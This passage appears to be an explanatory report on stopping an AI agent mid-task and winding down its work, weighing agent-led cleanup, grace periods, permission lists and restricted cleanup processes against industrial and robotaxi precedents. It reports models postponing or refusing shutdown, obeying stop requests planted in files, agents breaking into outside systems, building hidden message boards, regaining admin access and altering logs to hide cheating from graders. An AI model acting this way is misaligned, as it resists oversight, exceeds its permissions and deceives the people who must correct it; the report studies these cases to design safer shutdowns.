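Better preparation could have reduced the damage without any action after the signal. Microsoft suggests that programs take locks with a short time limit. If the agent's lock had expired after an hour, it would have cost the company at most $3,500 overnight instead of $35,000. The copy might then have been out of date, but the staff were going to delete it anyway.

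The company can issue commands for the first six actions through its own systems or the bank's, so a restricted program might be able to perform some of them. The other seven depend on people outside the company. A recipient may refuse to return a payment or may have already spent it, and the supplier may be unwilling to wait.

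## Leaving the wind-down to the agent being stopped

At 10 p.m. the company has no staff at work to carry out those 13 actions, but the agent is available. Instead of killing it, an operator could tell it to stop its normal work, clean up what it started and then shut down.

The agent probably has more information about its running projects than anyone else. It can report where the half-finished copy is, what each helper is doing and what it promised the supplier, which an employee would have to piece together from logs. It can also explain why it locked the table and what it was going to do next.

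The agent can also act immediately. If it dealt with the locked table and the rented cluster within 15 minutes, they would cost the company at most $1,000 instead of $40,000 by morning. The agent already has the permissions it needs, so nobody has to find a password at night.

The agent's advantage in knowledge may be smaller than it looks. If the harness logs every action, people have much of the same information. The agent can also write its explanations as it works, before anyone stops it. Agents can be bad at undoing their own work, too. In the flight-booking test by Perera and colleagues, an agent with written recovery instructions failed in all three runs.

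The agent can know what it did without knowing which of its actions were wrong. It presumably sent the six wrong payments because it thought they were correct, so it is poorly suited to identifying them. It can cancel the whole unsent batch without judging which payments are wrong. The case for using the agent is therefore strongest when the work is urgent and simple.

### Asking before cleaning up

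In one of a series of short stories written to illustrate corrigibility, Prince orders his household robot, Cora, into a coma from which she may never wake. She briefly considers warning him that she won't be able to help him, decides that he must know, and shuts down without protest. She gives little weight to any feeling that she should keep talking, because it might come from a flaw in her reasoning.

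In another story, Cora is painting Prince's car when he orders her to stop. If she stops at once, she may spill paint that is hard to clean up. She begins to put the brushes away while asking Prince whether to stop immediately or tidy up first. He lets her tidy up, and then she shuts down.

Cora points out the problem but leaves the decision to Prince. She starts on the brushes before he answers, which is harmless with brushes but might not be with payments. While waiting for an answer, an agent that followed her example should take only steps that somebody could easily reverse.

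This also requires someone the agent can ask. If Prince died or went missing without explanation, Cora would try to leave a note, finish the order she was carrying out and then go into a coma. That may be reasonable for an order that nobody has questioned, but the company has just told its agent to stop. If the agent finished its orders, the remaining 250 payments would go out. If an agent has been told to stop and nobody answers it, it should stop without cleaning up.

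The stories describe how a corrigible agent would behave, but not how to build one. An agent that wasn't corrigible could ask the same polite question to gain time.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wanted its models to behave. This October 2025 edition, which OpenAI has since replaced, required the model and the user to share an understanding of what the model was allowed to do when working autonomously, including a shutdown timer. Once the timer ran out, the model was to take no further action until somebody confirmed a new agreement. The model also had to ensure that any helpers obeyed requests to stop work, and it was not to adopt evading shutdown as a goal.

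The 2025 edition asked models to prepare for a sudden stop before doing anything irreversible. A model might save a backup, do a dry run, or write down what it had done and how to reverse it. As with Yudkowsky's abort button, most of the effort comes before the stop signal, so the model needs less authority afterwards.

OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes a new principle that the model should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop it.

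The new edition also lets users explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects, which they could not do in 2025, when that principle included the advice about sudden stops. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which compares the two editions, thezvi regrets the change but notes a view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI also warns that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

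*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, takes a different approach. Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgment rather than give it strict rules, but it makes human oversight a priority. When people with the proper authority act as a check on Claude, for instance by telling it to stop an action, Claude should not undermine them, even if it is confident in its own reasoning. Claude may openly refuse to take part in something it objects to, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not use illegitimate means to prevent a stop.

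Suppose a Claude model believed it had to finish the company's database copy to avoid harm. Under this approach, it could tell the company so, but it should not keep copying after the stop signal.

It is easier to check whether a model obeyed a timer than whether it respected human oversight, since a log shows whether it acted after the deadline. But even with a timer, somebody has to decide in advance whether the model should unlock the orders table before it stops, or the model has to use its judgment.

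### When the agent's judgment is in doubt

Leaving the wind-down to the agent is much riskier when operators are stopping it because they doubt its judgment than when its budget has run out or its server needs maintenance. The company's agent would keep its access to the bank, the database and the cluster, and would still decide what to do first and what to leave out.

The agent could misuse that authority in several ways. It could take longer than it needs. It could make new commitments, such as promising the supplier a delivery date or starting another helper to speed up the cleanup. It could remove evidence by deleting temporary files or releasing the cluster before anyone has saved the logs. It might also treat unfinished work as a reason to continue, for example by completing a partial copy because that seems the tidiest way to deal with it.

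None of this requires bad intent, and all of it may be hard to tell from ordinary cleanup. Under a freeze, any action after the signal is a sign that something has gone wrong, but during a wind-down people expect the agent to act, so they have to judge each action separately.

Even an AI that wanted to shut down might do harm before it did. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) examines a proposal to make being shut down an AI's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. The AI's makers would keep it in a sandbox that only a dangerously capable AI could break out of, and put an off switch just outside. The AI would do the useful work unless it was capable enough to break out, in which case it would do so and switch itself off.

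Conitzer identifies several ways this could go wrong. The AI might delay its shutdown while it made major changes to the world to make its plan, or a backup plan, less likely to fail. It might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it stayed off. If pressing the switch didn't shut it down, it might acquire resources to press the switch many more times to be sure.

Conflicting instructions could also cause a delay. If an AI had learned in training to complete every objective it received, it might finish its secondary work before shutting down, even after its makers had told it to shut down quickly.

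Conitzer's AI has shutdown as its goal, but the company's agent is only told to stop, so the argument doesn't predict what the agent would do. The argument does show why "make sure that nothing is left running" is a risky instruction. An agent could always check once more, or set up a monitoring program that would itself be left running.

Conitzer would ask the AI to shut down gracefully and quickly, but admits that this is hard to specify precisely. The two aims can also conflict, because a careful cleanup takes longer. More practically, Conitzer suggests making the off switch extremely simple, fast and reliable, so that the AI has little reason to prepare. Operators can similarly simplify a wind-down by making each cleanup action a single command.

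### How often models postpone or refuse

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond when told to stop in the middle of a task. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing software work and asked a model to respond. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six versions of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests.

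A model could agree to stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that an authorised operator had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also counted a model as non-compliant if it simply kept working.

| Source of the tasks | Did not comply | Explicitly postponed or refused |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems | 0.8% | about 0.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, tasks done by typing commands | 3.6% | about 1% |
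| SWE-chat, recorded sessions with real developers | 1.4% | about 1% |

The last column, calculated from the published percentages, slightly overstates the problem. In roughly a quarter of the postponements and refusals in SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and gave no reason for delay, but still chose the option to postpone.

The models included in these averages differed widely. Qwen 3.8 27B did not comply in 11.7 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in all three collections.

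Unfinished work was a common explanation. Depending on the collection, 26 to 34 per cent of the non-compliant responses either put the task first or described it as nearly finished. One model confirmed that a request was genuine but still postponed complying because it had completed a fix and not yet submitted it. A few responses treated the request as a deadline. These are the reasons stated in the responses and may not be the real causes.

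Rates were lowest in all three collections when the request included a notice that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the changes. This may be because the agent then has no reason to finish. Operators could include a similar line in their stop signals if it is true.

The signature check also affected compliance. In an earlier set of tests without one, non-compliance was usually higher, reaching 47.5 per cent for Qwen on Terminal-Bench. Some models also obeyed fake stop requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid one in files or query results that the agents read during their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did.

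A fake stop signal could do more damage if the agent is allowed to wind down its projects, because the agent might cancel legitimate payments or delete a good copy. An agent that can only freeze would lose time. An unverified signal should therefore pause the agent at most, and cleanup should wait until someone has confirmed the signal.

These tests covered only software tasks and recorded the response to a single request. A model that agreed to stop did not have to show that any process had ended, and none of the models had permission to clean up. The results therefore don't show how a model would use a wind-down, but they do show that operators can't assume a model will agree to stop.

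### A grace period

Operators can reduce the risk by limiting what the agent may do after the signal. Operating systems commonly ask a program to close, give it a short time to save its work, and then kill it if it is still running. An operator could do the same with an agent, giving it, say, 15 minutes to clean up.

A grace period limits delay as long as the agent can't control the timer or the forced stop. If the company's agent did nothing useful for 15 minutes, the lock and the cluster would cost $1,000 in that time. Operators should test the forced stop beforehand, because Joshi's harness reported a timeout without ending the command.

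But a time limit doesn't limit how much the agent does. An agent might be able to schedule hundreds of new payments in 15 minutes. The forced stop would also leave behind any helper the agent had started in the meantime. And a model that treats a stop request as a deadline would now have a real one, and might use the time to finish the original task.

The forced stop may also interrupt the cleanup. If the agent has deleted the half-finished copy but not yet unlocked the orders table, the company still loses $3,500 an hour. The agent should fix the most expensive problems first, when the steps can be done in that order, and no step should leave things worse than before if the agent is stopped right after it.

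### A fixed list of actions

The company could withdraw all the agent's permissions except those it needs for the first six of the 13 actions, from cancelling the payment batch to releasing the cluster. The harness or the outside services would reject any other request. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* proposed recording the limits on a model's work in a similar way, with entries for the tools it could use, the latest time it could act and the most it could spend.

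Such a list would prevent the agent from sending emails, starting helpers or completing the copy, but it would not ensure that the agent carries out all six actions in the right order. The agent might release the cluster too early, so the company should keep a separate copy of the logs that the agent cannot delete.

The list also has to be specific enough to be safe. Permission to "cancel payments" would let the agent cancel other departments' payments, while permission to cancel one particular batch would not. But the company can't name the batch until the agent has created it. The harness could add an entry to the list each time the agent starts something, so that the agent can cancel only what it started.

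### A ban on new commitments

A rule against new commitments would bar the agent from placing orders, renting machines, starting helpers or making promises after the signal. Software can enforce most of it by blocking purchases and new processes.

Promises are harder to block because they are made in ordinary language. The company's list includes telling the supplier who will answer and when, which is itself a promise. If the rule forbids that message, the supplier keeps waiting. If the rule lets the agent write freely, the agent could commit the company to almost anything. The company could let the agent send only a prepared message saying that the work has stopped and that a named employee will be in touch.

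Some compensating actions raise the same difficulty, since replacing a cancelled booking means making a new one. A strict ban would leave those actions to the staff.

The agent could reduce the problem by making its promises conditional. In another of the stories, a journalist presses Cora for an interview, and she agrees to come back the next day if nothing stops her. If the company's agent had told the supplier that its answer depended on the task continuing, stopping the agent would not have made it break its word.

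### Approval of a written plan

The company could also require the agent to propose a cleanup plan and wait for someone to approve it. Cora's question about the paint was a very short plan of this kind. The person approving the plan makes the decision and can remove items, such as any attempt by the agent to identify the six wrong payments.

Human review also takes time. If an employee on call needed 30 minutes to wake up, read the plan and answer, the lock and the cluster would cost $2,000 in the meantime. If nobody answered until morning, the company would pay as much as it would for a freeze. It could avoid some of this by approving a few safe actions in advance, such as cancelling the unsent batch.

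Approval provides less protection if people give it automatically. OpenAI warned in 2025 that users may get into this habit if a model asks them to confirm trivial actions, so a plan should be short and list the irreversible steps first. The harness should refuse any action that isn't in the approved plan, or the agent could propose one cleanup and carry out another.

The limits work better together, because each covers some of the gaps in the others. The person on call can turn the agent's plan into its list of permitted actions, leave out any new commitments and start a 15-minute timer. But the agent still decides what to report. If it had started a third helper and left it out of the plan, it could obey all four limits, shut down and leave the helper running, and only a record the agent didn't write would reveal the omission.

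## Handing the wind-down to people or a restricted process

The company can keep the agent out of the wind-down by giving the work to its staff or to a restricted cleanup process. The cleanup process is a separate program that the agent doesn't control and that may perform only a fixed list of actions. Whoever or whatever takes over needs information about what is running, permission to change it, and enough time to act before losses grow. The agent already had most of this, but its replacement has to get it from somewhere else.

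### Finding out what is running

People can work from incomplete information. An employee who finds half a copy of the orders table can look at the original, read the agent's notes and ask a colleague whether anyone needs the copy. A restricted process can cancel a payment batch whose number is on record, but it will miss any batch that nobody recorded.

However, agents can leave more records than people can read quickly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log of the agents' actions had more than 17,000 entries. Staff used their own AI agents to reconstruct what had happened, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial AI services they tried first had blocked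 the analysis because the log was full of attack commands, so they ran an openly available model on their own machines. A company that plans to rely on its staff for the wind-down should test its log-reading tools in advance.

Staff can also question the stopped agent without restoring its tools or permissions. This gets them some of the agent's knowledge, but the answers may be unreliable, so staff should treat them as leads to check against the logs. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 follow-up questions after the model had published malicious software during a security test. The model sometimes acknowledged that its actions might have had real consequences, but its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see what it said.

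### Permission to change it

The replacement's permissions should come from the operator, who can grant only those the cleanup needs. Tallam also proposes that delegated permissions expire. For example, the operator could give the cleanup process permission to cancel one particular batch, expiring at midnight. A faulty process could then do little damage. These limits held in every trial of Tallam's own software, but Tallam has not yet tested a complete system with a working agent.

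Narrow permissions don't help if the process uses them on the wrong thing. Tallam describes an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to misuse that authority. If the company's agent could edit the list of its own projects, it could add another department's payment batch, and the cleanup process would cancel that batch even though the agent had no right to cancel it. This is another reason for the harness to write the list. The process should also check with the bank who created a batch before cancelling it.

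Staff tend to have the opposite problem, because an employee with an administrator's password can deal with something nobody foresaw but can also delete the wrong database. The employee on call at 10 p.m. may not have the password. OpenAI plans to decide in advance who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart after an incident of this kind.

### Time to act

A restricted process can start within seconds, but a person or program has to trigger it. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about its agents at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At the company's $4,000 an hour, the same delay would cost about $22,000. Staff needed some of that time to find out which activity had caused the alert, and a faster cleanup program would not have helped with that.

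OpenAI has since given the teams that receive a severe alert 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds to the alert. Pausing a test by mistake does little harm because the test can usually be run again, but mistakenly pausing an agent that is handling customers' orders would be more disruptive.

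### Coordinated shutdown

Lu sets out a procedure that gives the urgent work to a program, called the shutdown controller, and leaves the investigation to people. It has seven steps:

1. The controller reads a protected record of everything the agent started or delegated, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use.
2. It disables any task that would start when the agent falls silent.
3. If the agent runs a service that has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over.
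4. The controller stops the agent.
5. It cancels running and pending tasks and disables schedules, along with any saved instructions or settings that could restart the work.
6. It withdraws the agent's access.
7. An independent verifier checks that nothing is still running.

Steps 2 and 3 have to come before the agent stops. If the company's agent also answered urgent customer messages at night, another program or an employee would have to take these over first, or customers would get no reply. But if the agent is sending wrong payments every minute, waiting for a replacement may do more harm than an hour of unanswered messages, so the company should decide beforehand which services justify a delay.

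The list of related work can also grow during the shutdown. Lu notes that if other agents have already used the stopped agent's saved instructions to start their own projects, those projects may have to stop too. The controller should probably keep searching the records until it finds nothing new.

Neither the agent nor the shutdown controller should be able to change the verifier's records or criteria. Otherwise a faulty controller could approve its own work, as Joshi's harness did when it reported that a command had been aborted while it was still running. For the company, the verifier could ask the bank for a list of pending payments, look for running helpers, and test whether the agent's old passwords still work. It would then record what it checked, what it found and what remains unresolved, so staff can decide whether a restart is safe.

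A successful check covers only the conditions the verifier tested. A check that looked for helpers only on the company's own servers would miss one on a rented machine. Lu also advises operators not to delay an urgent stop to verify it, so they may not know for some minutes whether the stop has worked.

Lu wrote the procedure for AI evaluations, where the testers control most of the surrounding systems, and presents it as a design without test results. The procedure is likely to be harder to follow for a company whose agent works through a bank, a cloud provider and a supplier, since each keeps separate records and handles cancellations differently.

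### When the records or permissions are wrong

Missing records can lead the company to stop too much as well as too little. If it knows that the two helpers are on a certain server but can't tell which processes belong to them, its only quick option may be to shut down the whole server, including the payroll program. Lu warns that a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks for this reason.

False records are harder to notice. In OpenAI's tests, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is some evidence that keeping records out of an agent's reach works, although OpenAI could count only the attempts it noticed.

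Even an accurate record goes out of date. The log may show that the agent locked the orders table at 9 p.m., but by 10 p.m. another program may hold the lock. A process that unlocked the table based on the log could interrupt that program halfway through a change. The process should check the current state of each project just before acting.

Excessive permissions make mistakes more damaging. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that responded to several stuck processes by issuing a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing, and OpenAI rated the incident as low severity. Allowing a cleanup process to kill only listed processes would prevent it from making the same mistake.

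Operators can't undo some effects, whatever permissions they have. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model working on a public contest to train a small language model posted its result on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although it had been told to post only in the company's internal chat. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. No harm came of it, but OpenAI could not have recalled the result.

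### The first cleanup at OpenAI

OpenAI cleaned up after its agents twice in July 2026. The first attempt failed largely because the people doing it didn't know what the agents had built. For weeks, agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. Late on 4 July, their activity overloaded the server and took it down.

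Staff opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. They found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas and altered settings. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' passwords. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 the next morning.

The rebuild also wiped the agents' message board, but only as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response, who had permission to act on the board, did not know about it or why it mattered, though others at OpenAI had seen parts of it. One team had noticed messages in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert had linked the alert to an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

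Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board on the rebuilt server, from which staff had removed the old one. Some of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea more obvious to them, and rebuilding the server could not undo the training.

### The second cleanup

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff had much more to remove.

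| Date | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active test runs |
| 20 July | Ended 6 groups of programs the models had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, and blocked the test from running again |
| By 23 July | Reported that all work involving the main model's family had shut down |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main model |
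| 29 July | Shut down one more version from the same family, which they had missed |

The last version was found six days after the report that everything had shut down. OpenAI describes it as little used, so missing it may have done no harm, but the case shows why a report of a complete shutdown needs checking. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and stop tests across the company by type of work, agent or task.

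Things the agents left behind were still dangerous after those agents were no longer active. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material from the earlier activity in a shared store and used it to regain administrator access. Freezing the earlier agents would not have prevented this if the key material had stayed in place. Staff therefore had to look for anything another agent could use, as well as anything still running.

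Where they couldn't be sure of finding everything, they wiped the machines they knew the agents had compromised and started a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage. Rebuilding takes longer than deleting known items, but it doesn't depend on having found them all. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives no end date for this work.

The agents had stored files in an outside account, and OpenAI's staff preserved these before removing them from public view, which proved useful almost at once. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face passwords in the files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. This helped to establish that both companies were investigating the same incident. If staff had deleted the files without saving them, they might have taken longer to make the connection.

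### Cleaning up on other people's systems

The agents did their damage from 11 to 13 July. By 16 July, Hugging Face had rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected passwords and keys, and begun replacing others as a precaution. It also advised its users to replace their own passwords and keys. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face had permission to change its own systems but knew little about the agents, while OpenAI could investigate the agents but had no authority over Hugging Face's systems.

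Other companies were affected too. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), OpenAI counted four affected accounts on four outside services. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it check what the models had done on its own network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Most details of the cleanup still come from the companies that carried it out.

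The incidents at Anthropic took much longer to discover. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models reached real organisations' systems during tests that were meant to be sealed off. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it.

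PyPI's system shows what a restricted process can and can't do. It removed the package quickly, without a request from Anthropic or a record of the agent's projects. But this didn't uninstall the package from the 15 systems that had installed it, and one of them had already leaked passwords that the model used to get into a security company's database. Dealing with that required people who knew about the package, and nobody at Anthropic did yet.

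Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It identified the three incidents a day later and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so their effects had gone unaddressed for at least about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and repairs were still under way on 30 July. Anthropic later reported that the model in one of the incidents had also deleted records at a real company.

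The search was incomplete. It covered about 141,000 test runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but some other runs also had internet access. In August, staff found a fourth incident, dating from January, among the runs the search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. It has since notified everyone affected. The agents had finished their runs long before anyone looked, so even an effective stop signal in July would have changed nothing for the affected organisations.

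### Dividing the thirteen actions

The company has much less to clean up, and it can divide the work by what each action requires. A restricted process can take the first 6 of the 13 actions, as long as it runs a check before each one, and the staff take the other 7.

| Action | Who does it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the batch of 250 payments | Process | The bank's records show that the agent created the batch |
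| Stop the two helpers (2 actions) | Process | Neither is working for another agent |
| Delete the half-finished copy | Process | Both helpers have stopped, and the original table is intact |
| Unlock the orders table | Process | The lock still belongs to the stopped agent |
| Release the rented cluster | Process | The logs are saved elsewhere |
| Ask for the return of the wrong payments (6 actions) | Staff | Each payment matches or fails to match its invoice |
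| Tell the supplier who will answer, and when | Staff | Somebody has taken over the order |

If a check fails, the process should skip that action and any that depend on it, and alert the employee on call. For example, if one helper is also working for another agent, the process can't safely delete the copy or unlock the table, so the table stays locked until a person decides what to do.

When every check succeeds, the process might finish in six minutes, during which the lock and the cluster would cost $400. Those costs would reach $6,000 if an employee took 30 minutes to respond and an hour to work out what was running, and $40,000 if nobody acted until 8 a.m. If the process cost $50,000 to build and maintain, it would pay for itself after two such incidents compared with a freeze until morning, but only after about nine compared with an employee on call. A company that rarely stops its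 agents may do better to pay someone to be on call.

The remaining seven actions can mostly wait for the staff, since the wrong payments have already gone out and the supplier's office is probably closed. In the morning, they have to compare the 150 completed payments with their invoices to find the 6 wrong ones, then ask those recipients to return the money. A program could help with the comparison, but if a recipient refuses, the staff may need to phone them or involve a lawyer.

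## Evidence from factories, trading systems and driverless cars

Companies have published only a few accounts of winding down an AI agent's work. Engineers have had to choose between halting and winding down other machines for decades, and after some failures, investigators documented in detail what stopped and what kept running.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. The examples here are not part of the standard.

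| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | A conveyor's motor loses power and the belt coasts to a halt |
| 1 | The machine makes a controlled stop, then the power goes off | A saw's motor brakes the blade and then loses power |
| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop and the power stays on | A robot arm stops, and its motors go on holding up a load |

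Killing an agent's process resembles category 0, and a grace period followed by a forced stop resembles category 1. A suspended agent that keeps its permissions is closest to category 2.

Cutting a machine's power immediately can leave it dangerous for longer. If a saw uses its own motor to brake the blade, the power cut also disables the brake, and the blade may take longer to stop. Killing an agent can similarly leave a lock in place if no other program would have released it.

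An escalator may have two kinds of stop. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority made ordinary halts with a "glide stop", which brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). An emergency stop takes effect at once, and pressing the button needlessly can injure riders.

### Why a chemical plant shuts down in sequence

A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so stopping it abruptly can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent, such as a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas.

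Suppose the material in a reactor gives off heat as it reacts, and a pump circulates water to cool it. If an operator cuts all power, no new material enters the reactor, but the pump also stops and the material already inside keeps heating up. It would be safer to stop the incoming material first, keep the pump running until the reaction dies down, and then turn it off. The pump has to keep running after the stop signal for the same reason that somebody has to keep permission to unlock the company's orders table.

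Plant designers work out the order of shutdown steps in advance, so that nobody has to invent it during an emergency. They also provide several layers of protection. An operator responds to an alarm first. If that fails, an automatic system closes valves when a measurement crosses a set limit, and relief valves and physical barriers contain what the automatic system misses. Plants are also commonly designed to move towards a safe state when they lose power or a signal. For example, a spring may close a valve unless electricity holds it open. A database lock that expires after an hour is similar, because nobody has to release it after the agent stops.

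The automatic system itself needs protection. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. A company that builds a restricted cleanup process should therefore protect it from outsiders as well as from the agent.

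US workplace law also allows for an orderly shutdown. When a court halts an operation because of an imminent danger, its order can't exclude the people needed to end the work "in a safe and orderly manner". After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. An employee who notices a danger can then raise it without knowing how to stop the unit safely.

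### What the law asks of AI systems

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to help run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14(4)(e), the person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it come to "a halt in a safe state".

The Act doesn't define a safe state. It requires the system's provider to build in the ability to stop, and the organisation using the system to ensure someone oversees it. But according to Perez, it doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence or with what expertise. It also doesn't settle who is responsible if a stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be unjustified. Another provision requires an organisation to suspend a system when it has reason to think the system poses certain risks, but doesn't give conditions for restarting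 it.

If the company's agent counted as high-risk, the Act's wording wouldn't settle whether the company could leave the orders table locked. A single definition might not be practical, because the same provision covers software that ranks job applicants and software that helps run a power grid. Technical standards could supply a definition for each kind of system, as they do for chemical plants.

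Most other AI rules contain even less about halting a system. Perez found the seven binding stop requirements in a survey of 40 laws, policies and company frameworks in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. No American instrument written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation, and none of the leading AI developers' own safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running.

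Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody and nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. For deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, people mostly had some practical means of intervening but no clear authority to use it. For physical harms and for AI agents, they mostly lacked the technical means. Two language models classified the incidents under rules Perez fixed beforehand, so some classifications may be wrong. The incidents also come from a database of harms, which probably misses systems that somebody stopped in time.

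### The Cruise car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, which also hit her. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened next from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

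| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software recorded a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 | It began moving again in order to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to its video, when it was already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detected that a wheel was slipping and began to slow the taxi |
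| 8.8 | The taxi came to rest |

The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) if her legs hadn't made the wheel slip. The software treated the slipping as a problem with the taxi's movement and did not detect the woman underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise had designed the second movement as a safety measure, to bring the taxi to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped position that reduces the risk of a crash. After a minor side collision, moving out of traffic may well be safer than stopping in the road. But the software had misidentified the collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that the engineering firm Exponent found in its investigation. The software failed to detect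 where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about the taxi's own position.

Koopman argues that the taxi, which waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, should at least have waited for remote staff. Its recent data showed a pedestrian who had probably been hit and had then disappeared from its tracking. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, so a pause of even a few seconds might have let somebody see her.

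Staying still would have prevented the dragging, but rescuers would still have had to free the woman from under the taxi, and they would have needed to know exactly where she was.

Cruise's handling of the information made matters worse for the company. Remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what officials were told, and Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Staff planned to show the full video rather than describe what happened, but connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging.

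California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing it of failing to disclose what had happened. The chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24 per cent of its workforce, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A wind-down includes telling people about irreversible effects, and Cruise's failure to do so contributed heavily to the damage it suffered.

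### The Waymo cars that stood still

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, another driverless-taxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and it stays where it is until they answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections in one day. But from about 5 p.m. that day, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service. It had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

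Waymo (2026) later told California's regulator that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 per cent of these, and somebody had to retrieve it in the rest. The total includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic or other drivers, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for remote staff. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts retrievals at 63 or more. It also reports that Waymo declined to tell a public hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic.

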